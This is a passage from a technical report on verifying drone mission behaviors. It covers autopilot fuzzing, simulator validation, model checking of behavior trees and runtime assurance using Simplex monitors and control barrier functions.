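A different approach, used by APL's Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), is to search for performance boundaries, where a slight change in the scenario causes a large change in the result, such as from success to failure. Mullins and colleagues demonstrated it on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a goal and then a recovery point before its battery ran out. Moving any of three obstacles could determine whether it succeeded. RAPT fits a statistical model to the runs so far, then picks the next scenario where the predicted score changes steeply or where it has run few scenarios. On mathematical test functions with known boundaries, it covered nearly the whole boundary in under half the runs that evenly spread sampling needed. The tool eases the growth in the number of cases, but going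 from two inputs to three still greatly increased the number of runs.

Fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of random or partly random inputs, came from computer security. Ordinary fuzzers detect software crashes, but an autopilot can fly a drone into the ground while its software keeps running. *PGFUZZ* (Kim, Ozmen and colleagues, 2021) therefore tests a simulated drone against 56 policies written in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and timing. One policy, from the manual of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, lets the parachute open only when the motors are armed and the drone is above a minimum altitude, not climbing, and not in an acrobatic mode. PGFUZZ changes a command, a setting or the surroundings, calculates how close the drone is to breaking a policy, and favors changes that bring it closer. It found that ArduPilot would release the parachute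 during a climb, after which the drone crashed.

In 48 hours, PGFUZZ found 156 previously unknown bugs in three autopilots, and developers acknowledged 106 of them. An attacker or a careless operator could trigger 77 percent of the violations by changing only configuration parameters.

PGFUZZ can find only violations of written rules. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for faults in the autopilot's calculations that no manual mentions. ArduPilot's helicopter and multicopter version alone has more than 4,000 settings and simulation variables. To narrow the search, the tool traces which variables feed into each calculation in the source code, matches them by name to settings, and varies the matching settings together. It found 87 bugs, including 78 new ones and 79 that PGFUZZ missed. Developers have so far confirmed 16 for fixing.

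Their opening example is a fault that ArduPilot's programmers have since fixed. The autopilot judged progress by an imaginary point that moved along the route at no less than a tenth of its normal rate. In a strong wind, the point could reach the waypoint while the drone was still hundreds of metres away. A play that ended "on reaching the waypoint" would then have reported success and handed over to the next play in the wrong place.

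*Mission (Im)Possible* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to search for autopilot flaws. One AI agent reads selected pieces of autopilot code and proposes a flaw, a second writes a test and runs it in a simulator, and a third reads the flight log to check whether the flaw appeared. The agents proposed 428 flaws in ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot. The system dropped 235 of these because software simulation could not show the decisive effect. Simulation can confirm, for example, that an autopilot accepted a command to open a gripper, but not that the gripper opened. The agents reported 147 of the remaining 193 as real, and two human experts cut these to 105 by removing errors and duplicates.

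Some of the 105 would make it harder for an operator to predict what a drone will do. PX4 checks a mission against the no-fly zones when the operator uploads it, but does not reliably check it again if the operator later adds a zone, so the drone can fly into an area the operator has just closed. In another case, a drone told to pause can switch to its holding mode but keep flying to the next waypoint because of a timing fault.

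We can't tell from a bug count how many bugs remain. Researchers also count different things, and more than half of the bugs ADGFUZZ found were memory overflows rather than navigation errors. Still, the two newer tools found many further faults in ArduPilot five years after it was tested with PGFUZZ. Some of those faults may be in newer code, but their discovery is a reason to doubt any playbook whose only evidence is that one search tool found nothing.

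### When the simulator is wrong

To check a simulator, engineers can replay a real flight in it. They feed in the recorded commands and the measured wind, then compare the simulated motion with the recorded motion. One common score is Theil's inequality coefficient:

```
U = RMS(y − s) / (RMS(y) + RMS(s))
```

Here y is the recorded signal, s is the simulated one, and RMS is the root mean square over the flight. U is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for the worst possible match, and engineers who fit aircraft models often accept values below about 0.3. If the recorded bank angle has an RMS of 10 degrees, the simulated one 9 degrees and the difference 3 degrees, U is 3/19, or about 0.16. Because U averages over the whole flight, a half-second disagreement at touchdown barely changes the score of a half-hour flight, yet the Watchkeeper accidents depended on how the computer interpreted such moments.

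Engineers also compare simulated and live outcomes, which takes more flights. Suppose a simulator predicts success on 90 percent of flights, and 8 of 10 live flights succeed. The result fits the prediction, but a play with a true success rate of 60 percent would still succeed on at least 8 of 10 flights about one time in six. The comparison must also use flights that engineers didn't use to adjust the simulator, because matching those flights doesn't show that it can predict new ones.

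More simulated runs reduce the uncertainty about the simulated failure rate, but they don't correct errors in the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts the outcome of a fraction d of real flights, the real failure rate can be as high as the simulated rate plus d. For example, thirty thousand runs without a failure put the simulated rate below 0.01 percent. But if 2 percent of real landings are on wet runways, which the simulator leaves out, and half of those fail, the real failure rate is about 1 percent, a hundred times that bound.

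Testers can estimate d by comparing the simulator's verdicts with live flights. By the 3/n rule, even if sixty flights all match the simulator's verdicts, d could still be as high as 5 percent. Testers can learn more from each flight by checking the simulator's physics instead of its verdict, since one flight yields thousands of measurements of speed, turn rate and signal strength. These measurements help improve the simulator's equations, but they can reveal a missing equation only if a flight happens to meet the conditions where it matters. AFRL's *WeaponONE demonstrates Digital Twin technologies that deliver software-defined capabilities* sets out the WeaponONE program's plan for a closer link between simulation and flight through digital twins, which are virtual copies of individual weapons that exchange data with them in both directions.

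Leaving a source of error out of a simulation can change a test's result without anyone noticing. The early RAPT work assumed that a scenario always ends the same way. Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, added disturbances in the ocean current and drift in the vehicle's estimate of its own position. They generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times. In three runs of the same scenario, the vehicle once succeeded completely, once stayed safe but failed its mission, and once completed the mission but broke a safety rule. Its path planner did not account for error in the position estimate, so it sometimes cut through a no-go area that its sonar could not detect. In a simulator without drift, a tester would have run the scenario once and recorded whichever result came up. The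 noise also made the search less effective, and when it blurred the boundaries between outcomes enough, RAPT did no better than evenly spaced sampling.

Simulators can also overstate risk. Lee and colleagues used one that left out the early traffic alerts pilots get before ACAS X tells them to maneuver, which made sudden swerves toward another aircraft more likely than in real life. But the simulator also had noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, and both simplifications could hide failures.

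### How much weight simulation can bear

The case for relying mainly on simulation is that live tests cannot cover most of the situations that matter. In AFCEA's *Air Force Advances Weapons That Collaborate*, Colonel Garry Haase, who commanded AFRL's munitions directorate, argued that simulation lets engineers study larger groups of weapons without buying them. A test range has more trouble tracking the weapons as their number grows. No air force will ever fly the 6,840 triples, so the same reasoning applies to them.

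Critics doubt that simulation and test flights can support a strong claim. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only fairly modest levels of reliability. *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a 2021 analysis of ArduPilot and PX4, describes bugs whose symptoms appear only in flight. Testing can also miss human actions, as in the RQ-4B crash in North Dakota. *HIFuzz* (2023), which describes a fuzzer for human interaction with small drones, criticizes an earlier tool for leaving out both human actions and physical tests.

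Ashmore (2014), of the British defence ministry's science laboratory, is more hopeful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

How much simulation and test flights can show depends on the acceptable failure rate. If a commander will accept one failed search in a hundred, 300 clean simulator runs are useful evidence, provided the simulator has been closely checked against live flights. For a collision with an airliner, no feasible number of runs is enough, so the argument has to rest on something other than the number of clean runs.

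Simulation is more dependable for finding faults than for ruling them out. When a search finds a failure, engineers can read the code and repeat the case on real hardware to learn whether it is genuine, but a search that finds no failures gives them no such case to check. This is a good reason to fly the cases that look doubtful in simulation. APL designed RAPT to pick them, so that ranges would not use scarce live tests on outcomes they could already predict. Flights near a performance boundary also test the simulator where a small error would change the predicted result. But these flights are not a representative sample of operations, so testers cannot also use them in the 3/n formula.

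## What can be proved about a single play?

Simulation samples the runs that a play might take, while model checking covers all of them, provided that an engineer can write the play as a finite set of states with steps between them. The engineer states the requirement in a formal language, and a program called a model checker searches every state the play can reach. It either finds no violation or prints a counterexample, which is a step-by-step listing of a run that breaks the requirement. The reliability of the result depends on how well the model matches the vehicle.

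### A play small enough to check by hand

Suppose a drone must fly along a road to a convoy parked three cells away. At every tick, either the drone advances one cell or a gust holds it in place. The play ends when it reaches the convoy. The model has four states, one for each cell from 0 to 3. It assigns no probability to gusts, so the checker follows both possibilities at every tick.

The requirement "the drone always eventually reaches the convoy" is false, and the counterexample is a run in which a gust blows at every tick forever. The similar-sounding requirement "the drone can always still reach the convoy" is true, because a few calm ticks would get it there from any cell. An operator who calls the play wants the first to hold and could easily mistake the second for it.

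Temporal logic, a version of which PGFUZZ uses for its policies, can distinguish the two requirements. G means "always", F means "eventually", A means "on every run from here" and E means "on at least one run from here". The first requirement is `AG AF arrived` and the second is `AG EF arrived`. Both formulas are written in computation tree logic (CTL). The other common language, linear temporal logic (LTL), lacks A and E and describes what must hold along each run separately. LTL can express the first requirement but not the second, because a single run doesn't include the turns the drone could have taken but didn't.

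*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast with a drone that picks its direction arbitrarily on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The checker refutes "always eventually" with a counterexample in which the drone shuttles north and south forever, but it confirms "can always still". An engineer can prove the first requirement by assuming that the bad luck ends at some point, which theorists call a fairness assumption, but the proof puts no limit on the flight time.

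Now give the drone on the road a battery with five units and let every tick use one. There are 24 combinations of cell and charge. The checker begins with the starting state, adds every state that one tick can lead to, and repeats this until nothing new turns up, which happens after 18 states. It then works backward from the arrivals and marks each state from which some run still leads to the convoy. A reachable state without a mark refutes "can always still reach the convoy", and the shortest way into one is this:

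```
start    cell 0, battery 5
gust     cell 0, battery 4
gust     cell 0, battery 3
gust     cell 0, battery 2    (three cells to go)
```

With the battery gauge at 40 percent, the drone will keep flying for two more ticks but can no longer succeed. A tester who watched only for an empty battery would record the failure two ticks late. The counterexample also points to a guarantee that does hold: with at most two gusts, the drone arrives within five ticks.

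Eighteen states can be listed on one page, but every added variable multiplies the number. On a map of 100 by 100 cells with 100 levels of charge, one drone has a million possible states and three drones have 10^18. Engineers call this state explosion. Modern checkers reduce the problem by storing a set of states as a logical formula instead of a list, or by passing the whole question to a solver for such formulas, but they do not eliminate it.

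### Writing the requirement down

Few operators or test engineers write temporal logic, so researchers have collected templates. Humphrey, Wolff and Topcu, in *Formal Specification and Synthesis of Mission Plans for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, list a dozen or so for drone missions. Some of them look like this when the drones from the convoy example have to visit a bridge (p) and a wood (q), with U standing for "until":

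| Pattern | Formula | Meaning for the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬p | No drone ever goes to the bridge |
| Coverage | F p ∧ F q | Drones visit both places, in any order |
| Recurrent coverage | G F p ∧ G F q | Drones keep returning to both places |
| Sequencing | F (p ∧ F q) | A visit to the bridge, with a visit to the wood after it |
| Avoidance | ¬q U p | No drone enters the wood until one has reached the bridge |

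A drone that flies to the wood, then to the bridge, then back to the wood satisfies the sequencing formula. If the commander wanted the bridge first because an air-defense unit there covers the wood, the formula permits the flight that the order was meant to prevent. The engineer has to add the avoidance pattern to rule that flight out.

Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, describe the same mistake with a robot that must "visit the kitchen and the office". They derived 22 patterns from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature and tested them on 1,251 formal specifications written by others. The patterns could produce 1,154 of these, or about 92 percent. They also examined 441 further requirements in ordinary language and found most of them ambiguous. To choose a template, a person has to decide which of the possible meanings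 they want.

*HyCIRCA* (Goldman, Bryce and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for play calling that takes a play's goals and constraints from an interface called Playbook, translates them into temporal logic, and generates a controller that satisfies them. An earlier version of its planner produced a real example of a drone that is safe because it never takes off. When engineers gave the planner an aircraft whose landing gear could fail, with no way to repair the gear or land safely without it, the planner quickly found a safe plan, which was to stay on the runway.

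Goldman and colleagues therefore check goals as well as safety, and they separate weak reachability (some run reaches the goal) from strong reachability (every run does). For firefighting aircraft, they propose requiring the tanker to put out a fire within a set time after a spotter reports it. The planner can reject an unfinished plan as soon as it can lead to disaster, because adding the rest will not help, but a plan that does not yet reach the goal may still do so once it is complete.

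Humphrey and colleagues use the checker as a planner. They have it try to prove that no set of routes can satisfy the mission, and any counterexample is a set of routes that does. In one trial, four drones had to reach the same point on a five-by-five grid at the same moment from four directions. With two rules that kept particular pairs of drones apart, one solving method took about half a second. With four such rules it took 492 seconds, while a second method still took less than a third of a second. When the drones flew at different altitudes and needed no such rules, the second method was slower. The size of a play alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a check will finish before the mission ends.

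### Rules of the air

Flight rules are a natural source of requirements because human pilots have to obey them too. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues took three from the British rules of the air. An aircraft must turn right when another approaches head-on, must make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission. The first two can conflict, so the researchers wrote the second to apply only when nothing is approaching.

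Two models of the drone's decision software satisfied all three rules. The first was a set of simple reactions ("if an aircraft approaches head-on, turn right"), and the model checker Spin needed only milliseconds to check each rule. The second was written in a programming language for agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. It contained 44 plans, and checking each rule took minutes or hours.

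The researchers then planted a typical programming error in the second model, so that avoiding a collision no longer took priority over navigation. The drone would begin a turn to the right and then turn left because its route went that way. The checker found the error when it checked the model against the first rule.

They also programmed the drone to break that rule when an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing. The aircraft's pilot probably intends to turn left, and the safer response is to turn left as well. The researchers had to change the requirement along with the program, because the safer turn would have violated the old wording. British flight rules run to about 15,000 words and rely on notions such as "danger of collision", so somebody would have to make many such judgments before a proof could cover all the rules.

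Spin has since been used on more complete software. *Formal Verification of an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes models of key modules of ICAROUS, an autonomy system for uncrewed aircraft. One reason it gives for modeling them is that integration tests cover only a small share of what the modules can do together.

### Checking a whole behavior tree

A straightforward translation of a behavior tree into a model treats every visit to a node as a separate step. A tree with 100 nodes may need more than 100 steps for a single tick, and at each step the model must remember which node is active and what the others have returned. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska and Johnson, 2022) reported checks on a tree of just over 100 nodes. The 2026 version of the BehaVerify tool handles trees twenty times that size.

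The gain comes from compressing each tick into one step, which Serbinowska and colleagues call fastforwarding. Within a tick, each node runs at most once and in an order the tree fixes in advance, so the values at the end of the tick are a function of the values at the beginning. Suppose one node adds 1 to a counter x and a later node compares the counter with 10. The tool writes x + 1 into the comparison, so the model needs no intermediate state. If a node makes an arbitrary choice, the single step branches. In a small example, fastforwarding reduces two ticks from 15 steps under the node-by-node translation to two steps.

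The compression discards nothing that matters to a property about ticks, and an engineer can still refer to a variable's value partway through one. The two translations also gave the same verdict wherever the slower one finished. Their speeds were very different on a family of artificial trees, with a limit of five minutes per check:

| Nodes | CTL, one step per tick | CTL, one step per node | LTL, one step per tick | LTL, one step per node |
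|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.02 s | 0.62 s | 0.38 s | 3.54 s |
| 263 | 0.11 s | 53.03 s | 4.27 s | over 5 min |
| 519 | 0.24 s | over 5 min | 13.62 s | over 5 min |
| 2,055 | 2.24 s | over 5 min | 153.65 s | over 5 min |

The last row is less impressive than its node count suggests, because the number of states in the compressed model depends on the variables and their ranges. The tree with 2,055 nodes had only 8,200 states. A published controller for a drone flying in three dimensions had just over 30 nodes but about 7.5 million reachable states, and checking that the drone stayed below its height limit took 87 seconds. After the researchers moved the controller's memory out of the nodes and into shared variables, the reachable states fell to about 95,000 and the same check took half a second. For a playbook designer who wants verifiable plays, how much information a play has to store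 matters more than how many branches it has.

#### The battery check that never ran

That drone controller is a case study in *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (Ingrand, 2025), which presents a rival tool. When Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt the tree, they also required the landing action to be active whenever the battery is critical, which Ingrand's temporal-logic properties had not covered. The checker found that the rebuilt tree can violate this requirement.

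In the counterexample, the battery first runs low and the drone starts a navigation action. While that action is running, the battery becomes critical. The Sequence above the action has memory, so the next tick resumes the running branch and skips the one that contains the battery checks and the command to land, and the drone keeps flying. In a test that drained the battery straight to critical, the drone would have landed correctly.

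Ingrand's tool could have expressed the same requirement, but on the rebuilt tree it ran out of time even on the height limit. Serbinowska and colleagues sensibly conclude that people check more properties when checking is quick. However, the two tools follow different tree libraries, and the one behind BehaVerify has no direct equivalent of a Sequence with memory, so the flaw appeared in the closest reconstruction they could make. The original contains memory nodes, so it very likely has the flaw too, but replaying the counterexample on the original software would show whether it does.

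BehaVerify found a similar conflict of priorities in a Mars rover example from earlier research. The requirement that the rover hibernate in a storm fails because the behavior tree handles low power first.

#### Two drones with neural networks

A tree may also use a neural network to make a decision. Serbinowska and colleagues trained two networks to steer a drone around 22 obstacles on a ten-by-ten grid. Each network takes four whole numbers, which give the positions of the drone and the goal, and picks one of four directions or no move. One network matched all of its training data, and the other matched 99.95 percent.

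Each network takes four numbers with ten possible values each, which makes 10,000 possible inputs. The tool ran each network on all of them and stored the answers in a table, so the checker did not have to analyze the thousand neurons inside, and its results are exact for these two networks. For each drone, the checker proved in less than a second that it avoids every obstacle on every run. Only the perfect network always gets the drone to its goal. With the other, the checker found a run in which the network repeatedly picks an action that makes no progress, so the drone stops short of its goal and stays there.

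Even an error rate of one in 2,000 can strand the drone, because the errors do not occur at random. If the network wrongly outputs "no move", the drone stays in the same cell, so at the next tick the network receives the same four numbers and gives the same output. Any flight that enters that cell gets stuck there, though flights that avoid it are unaffected by the error. Examining the network by itself would reveal a few wrong outputs, but not that one of them strands the drone.

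The table also limits the method, because a network that reads a camera image has far too many possible inputs to list. BehaVerify offers other encodings for larger inputs, but the experiment did not use them.

### Proofs that cover every size

Some plays have no fixed number of vehicles. One protocol, published in 2008, lets any number of drones divide a perimeter among themselves, exchanging what they know only when they meet. The original article gave a proof by hand, supported by extensive simulations, and close to 200 later works cited it. Engineers then modeled the protocol with three drones, and the checker found a counterexample to one step of the proof, the limit on how long the drones need before they all have correct information. The protocol's overall time limit held for three drones, but that analysis ran for 18 days on a machine with 80 processor cores, and nobody could extend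 it to four drones.

A theorem prover avoids the enumeration by checking a logical argument in which the numbers can remain variables. The argument usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible action preserves. For a drone with b units of battery that is d cells from home, the invariant could be b ≥ d, which means the drone can always get back. Flying one cell outward leaves b − 1 units and d + 1 cells, so the play may allow this only if b ≥ d + 2. Flying one cell home lowers both by one, which preserves the invariant. These two cases cover every battery capacity and road length.

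They do not cover a gust on the way home, which uses a unit without bringing the drone closer. If b equals d at that moment, the invariant fails. The prover would leave this case unproved, and the engineer would have to add a reserve or assume a limit on the wind.

Tadiello and Troubitsyna (2022), in *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B*, apply the technique to behavior trees. Event-B is a formal method in which software lists every statement that needs proof, such as "this action preserves that invariant". Their model has four layers: single nodes, trees, the rules for ticking, and one particular tree. The rules for ticking need proof only once, so a designer checks a new tree in the last layer. The designer must still find an invariant strong enough for the proof to succeed, which is often the hard part. The model leaves out nodes that run several children at once.

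Provers can work on program code as well as on models. SPARK Ada is a restricted form of the Ada programming language in which programmers state what each routine requires and ensures, so that a tool can prove that the code complies. Webster and colleagues mention that Sward used it to prove that software for cooperating drones was correct. Such a proof removes the doubt about whether the model matches the program, but not about whether the compiler, processor and airframe behave as the program requires.

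### Between the model and the vehicle

Every model simplifies, and how it simplifies affects whether a proof about it holds for the vehicle. In the model of the drone on the road, a gust may come at any tick, which is worse than real weather. A safety property that holds under those gusts also holds under milder ones, though the checker may report failures that no real wind would cause. If a model instead leaves out something harmful, a proof about it may not hold for the vehicle.

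Humphrey and colleagues' road map errs in this second way. They neglect acceleration and assume a top speed of 90 kilometres an hour and a step of 60 seconds, so the points along a road lie 1.5 kilometres apart, too far apart to represent a separation of 30 metres. To keep two drones apart, they require that the drones never occupy the same point at the same step. Two drones flying toward each other from neighboring points can satisfy this rule by trading places, even though they could collide on the way, because the model doesn't represent their positions between steps.

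A finer grid would help, but the number of states grows much faster than the number of cells. In *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024), a simple robot had about 500,000 reachable states on a grid of 18 by 18 cells and about 4 million on one of 30 by 30, an eightfold increase in states for less than three times as many cells. Goldman and colleagues instead check a plan at several levels of detail. They find a candidate with a coarse model, then check it with a second model that adds clocks and a third that adds the equations of motion. The third check took so much computation that they ran it only on controllers that had passed the second.

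Goldman and colleagues' solver for the equations of motion loosens each equation by a small numerical tolerance and looks for a run that leads to failure. If the loosened equations allow no such run, the exact ones don't either, so proofs that a plan avoids failure are sound. But a run that reaches the goal under the loosened equations may miss it under the exact ones, so the team had to add a separate search for exact solutions before they could prove that a plan reaches its goal.

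A proof can hold even when a sensor fails. The agent that Webster and colleagues verified turns right whenever it *believes* that an aircraft is approaching. The model lets the sensor unit raise alerts at any moment, so the proof covers every possible series of alerts, including one in which an aircraft approaches and the sensor never detects it. The agent then believes that the sky is clear, flies straight on and satisfies the formula. The proof establishes that the drone makes the right decision on the information it has, but other evidence must show that the information is right. The Watchkeeper that registered a landing while still in the air would have passed a check of this sort.

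Requirements can be missing altogether, as the battery requirement was, and a model can also omit part of the world. For the drone boat that capsized its towboat, modeling the stand-off rule in open water would have produced a correct but useless proof, because no state in the model would include a towline.

A proof about a behavior tree holds only for the library used to run the tree, because some of the tree's characteristics depend on the library, as *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (Colledanchise and Natale, 2021) also notes. A team that moves its playbook to another library has to repeat the proof. BehaVerify also assumes that nodes return instantly and that the surroundings change only between ticks. It runs the children of a parallel node one after another, and it has no built-in way to represent how long an action takes.

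Two of the tools narrow this gap by using the same description for verification and execution. Ingrand's tool translates the tree into a formal model and runs that model on the robot in place of the usual tree software. BehaVerify generates Python code from the file it checks, and researchers have used this method to put verified trees on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. It also generates a second program in another language, so engineers can compare the two programs with each other and with the model. Neither tool addresses errors in the vehicle's map or failures of its sensors.

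A counterexample is useful even when the model is crude, because engineers can try it on the real software. The masked battery check, for example, takes a few ticks to describe, and a team could reproduce it on a bench by lowering a simulated voltage during a navigation action. If the fault doesn't appear, the team has learned where the model is wrong and can correct it. If the work produced only proofs about such simplified models, it would be better to spend the money on test flights.

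Model checking is also better than sampling at finding rare coincidences, such as the Fire Scout's suspected fault, in which a command arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to start. A checker explores branches regardless of how rarely they occur, so it would follow this one in its first search, provided the engineer's model allowed a command to arrive at that moment. A model in which the surroundings change only between ticks might leave that case out.

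## How does runtime assurance keep an unproven behavior within safe limits?

A model checker cannot verify some behaviors, such as a neural network that reads camera images, and a play that changes every week would need a new proof every week. Runtime assurance leaves such a behavior unproven and puts a small, proven monitor between it and the vehicle's actuators. While the play runs, the monitor checks each command and replaces any that would make a violation of the safety limits unavoidable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime assurance as a complement to work done before fielding, in which tests supply the monitor's thresholds and verification supplies the properties it enforces.

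### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance usually uses the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while a system was running. The primary controller is capable but unproven, and here it includes the play and everything the play uses to produce commands. The backup controller is simple and performs a basic maneuver, such as braking or flying in a circle. A monitor compares the vehicle's state and the proposed command with the safety limits, and a switch passes on either the primary controller's command or the backup controller's.

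Only the monitor, the backup controller and the switch need high assurance. Lui Sha, who originated the architecture, explains why with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot prove a fast one. They run the fast one inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. The wrapper then checks in one pass that the output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, because checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it.

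There is no simple test of whether a steering command is the right one, but a monitor can test whether the vehicle would still be recoverable after carrying it out. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept the rest without proof that they are right. His example from practice is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, and was meant to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a second controller could handle. The second controller used control laws from the 747, which had by then been in service for over 25 years.

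Sha lists three conditions that this arrangement needs to work. Faults in the unproven software must not corrupt the proven parts, the proven parts must run on time, and the backup must work despite every fault the engineers have assumed possible. A play that can overwrite the monitor's memory, or keep the processor so busy that the monitor runs late, defeats the design even if the monitor's logic is perfect.

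In a playbook, the monitor sits below the plays and checks commands regardless of which play produced them, so engineers don't need a separate safety proof for every sequence of plays or every parameter value. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers also don't have to repeat the proof when somebody changes the primary controller, but that they still need some confidence in that controller. A good monitor would keep a badly written search play safe, but the drones might spend the whole flight circling under the backup controller.

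### Allowed states and safe states

To say exactly what the monitor protects, engineers describe the vehicle by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed. Each safety limit becomes a function φ that is zero or positive while the vehicle respects the limit. For two drones that must stay 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. The constraint set contains every state in which the vehicle has not broken a limit:

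```
C_A = { x : φ_i(x) ≥ 0 for every limit i }
```

Being in the constraint set is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. The safe set C_S is the smaller set of states from which the vehicle can stay within its limits forever, given what its brakes, engine and control surfaces can do. Its defining property is forward invariance, which means that a vehicle that starts inside the set never leaves it:

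```
if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for every t ≥ t₀
```

Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the controller as well as the vehicle. A set that is safe with hard braking may not be safe with gentle braking. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that any controller could achieve. No monitor can protect a vehicle outside it, and a monitor that confines the vehicle to a smaller set will sometimes override harmless commands.

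Suppose that a ground vehicle drives straight toward the edge of its permitted area at 20 metres a second (v), and its brakes can slow it by 4 metres a second every second (a). Its stopping distance is

```
v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m
```

At 49 metres from the edge, the vehicle is still in the constraint set but has left the safe set. A monitor that checked only for the edge would let the play keep driving for more than two seconds. The monitor must switch to the backup braking controller at least 50 metres from the edge.

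In practice, the monitor needs time to read its sensors and act. If it reacts half a second late, the vehicle covers another 10 metres at 20 metres a second, so the switch has to happen at 60 metres. This assumes that the play holds its speed during the half second. But the play is unproven, and it might do the worst thing available, which is to accelerate. If it accelerates at 4 metres a second squared, the vehicle covers 10.5 metres during the delay and is then moving at 22 metres a second:

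```
10.5 + 22² / (2 × 4) = 10.5 + 60.5 = 71 m
```

The half-second delay therefore adds 21 metres, of which 11 come from distrust of the play.

Makers of self-driving cars use the same calculation. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from Intel's Mobileye, the minimum gap to the car in front allows for a response time, acceleration during that time, and then braking. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the full formula, which yields 71 metres when the car in front is standing still and the other numbers are as above. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rear car may do anything during the response time, and that the worst case is accelerating at the maximum rate.

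An airplane cannot stop at the boundary, so its backup has to be something it can keep doing, such as flying in a circle. A drone flying at 50 metres a second and banking at 30 degrees turns with a radius of about 440 metres. If it is heading straight for a no-fly zone, it must start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. It will eventually run out of fuel, so "forever" in the definition means until a person or another routine takes over.

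### A set computed in advance or a way out simulated on board

In the braking example, the vehicle is safe while h(x) = d − v²/(2a) is zero or positive, where d is the distance to the edge, v is the speed and a is the braking deceleration. Hobbs and colleagues call this an explicit safe set. Engineers compute it before the mission, so the monitor only has to evaluate h for the state that a proposed command would lead to. At ten checks a second, a vehicle travelling at 20 metres a second covers two metres between checks. If it is 51 metres from the edge, one more step at constant speed would bring it to 49 metres, where h is negative, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes.

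Few vehicles have such a convenient formula. A general method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, treats the problem as a game in which the controller maximizes the smallest future safety margin, while the wind and other disturbances are assumed to minimize it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses the term "maximal robust safe set" for the states from which the controller can keep the margin from ever going negative. Programs usually solve this game on a grid of states, so they run into state explosion. For example, a quadcopter model with 12 variables, each divided into 50 steps, has more than 10^20 grid points. Methods that need less computation tend to give a safe set much smaller than the true one.

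An implicit safe set avoids the grid. Whenever the play proposes a command, the monitor simulates the vehicle carrying it out and the backup controller then taking over. It accepts the command if the simulated vehicle stays within its limits for a fixed time T and ends in a backup set, a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe forever. A parked ground vehicle is in such a set, and so is an airplane in a clear loiter circle. The monitor needs to check only the state the vehicle is about to enter. If the operator closes another area during the flight, the next simulation can include it, whereas an explicit set might need recomputing. The US Air Force uses this approach to keep F-16s from flying into the ground.

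The weakness of this approach is that it relies on an accurate simulation. If the simulation leaves out a steady disturbance that accelerates the vehicle at half a metre per second squared, its predicted position will be off by about 6 metres after five seconds and 25 metres after ten. Hobbs and colleagues note that the monitor can use a shorter simulation if engineers have computed a larger backup set in advance, so most designs combine the two. The simulation also misses whatever happens between its time steps, so engineers make the steps short or add a margin to the limits.

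### A hard switch or a minimal correction

A Simplex switch passes on the primary command unchanged until the last safe moment and then replaces it completely with the backup's command. If the switch returns control as soon as the vehicle is safe again, a play that keeps commanding full throttle will make the vehicle alternate between accelerating and braking at the edge of the safe set. This alternation, called chatter, wears out actuators. A latched switch prevents it by staying with the backup until a release condition is met, such as the vehicle stopping or an operator approving the play's return, but this interrupts the play for longer.

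The alternative is a safety filter that changes each command as little as possible. It often uses a control barrier function, which is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter solves a small optimization problem at each step:

```
choose u in U that minimizes   ‖u − u_des‖²
subject to                     L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ −α(h(x))
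```

Here u_des is the command from the play, u is the command the vehicle will carry out, and U is the set of commands the actuators can produce. The vehicle moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state would change with a zero command and g describes the effect of the command. L_f h is the rate at which h would change from f alone, and L_g h is the change in that rate for each unit of command, so the left side of the inequality is the rate at which the safety margin h is changing. On the right side, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 that sets how fast the margin may shrink. The margin may shrink quickly deep inside the safe set but not at all on the boundary, so the vehicle cannot cross it. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect as requiring a system to slow down as it approaches the boundary.

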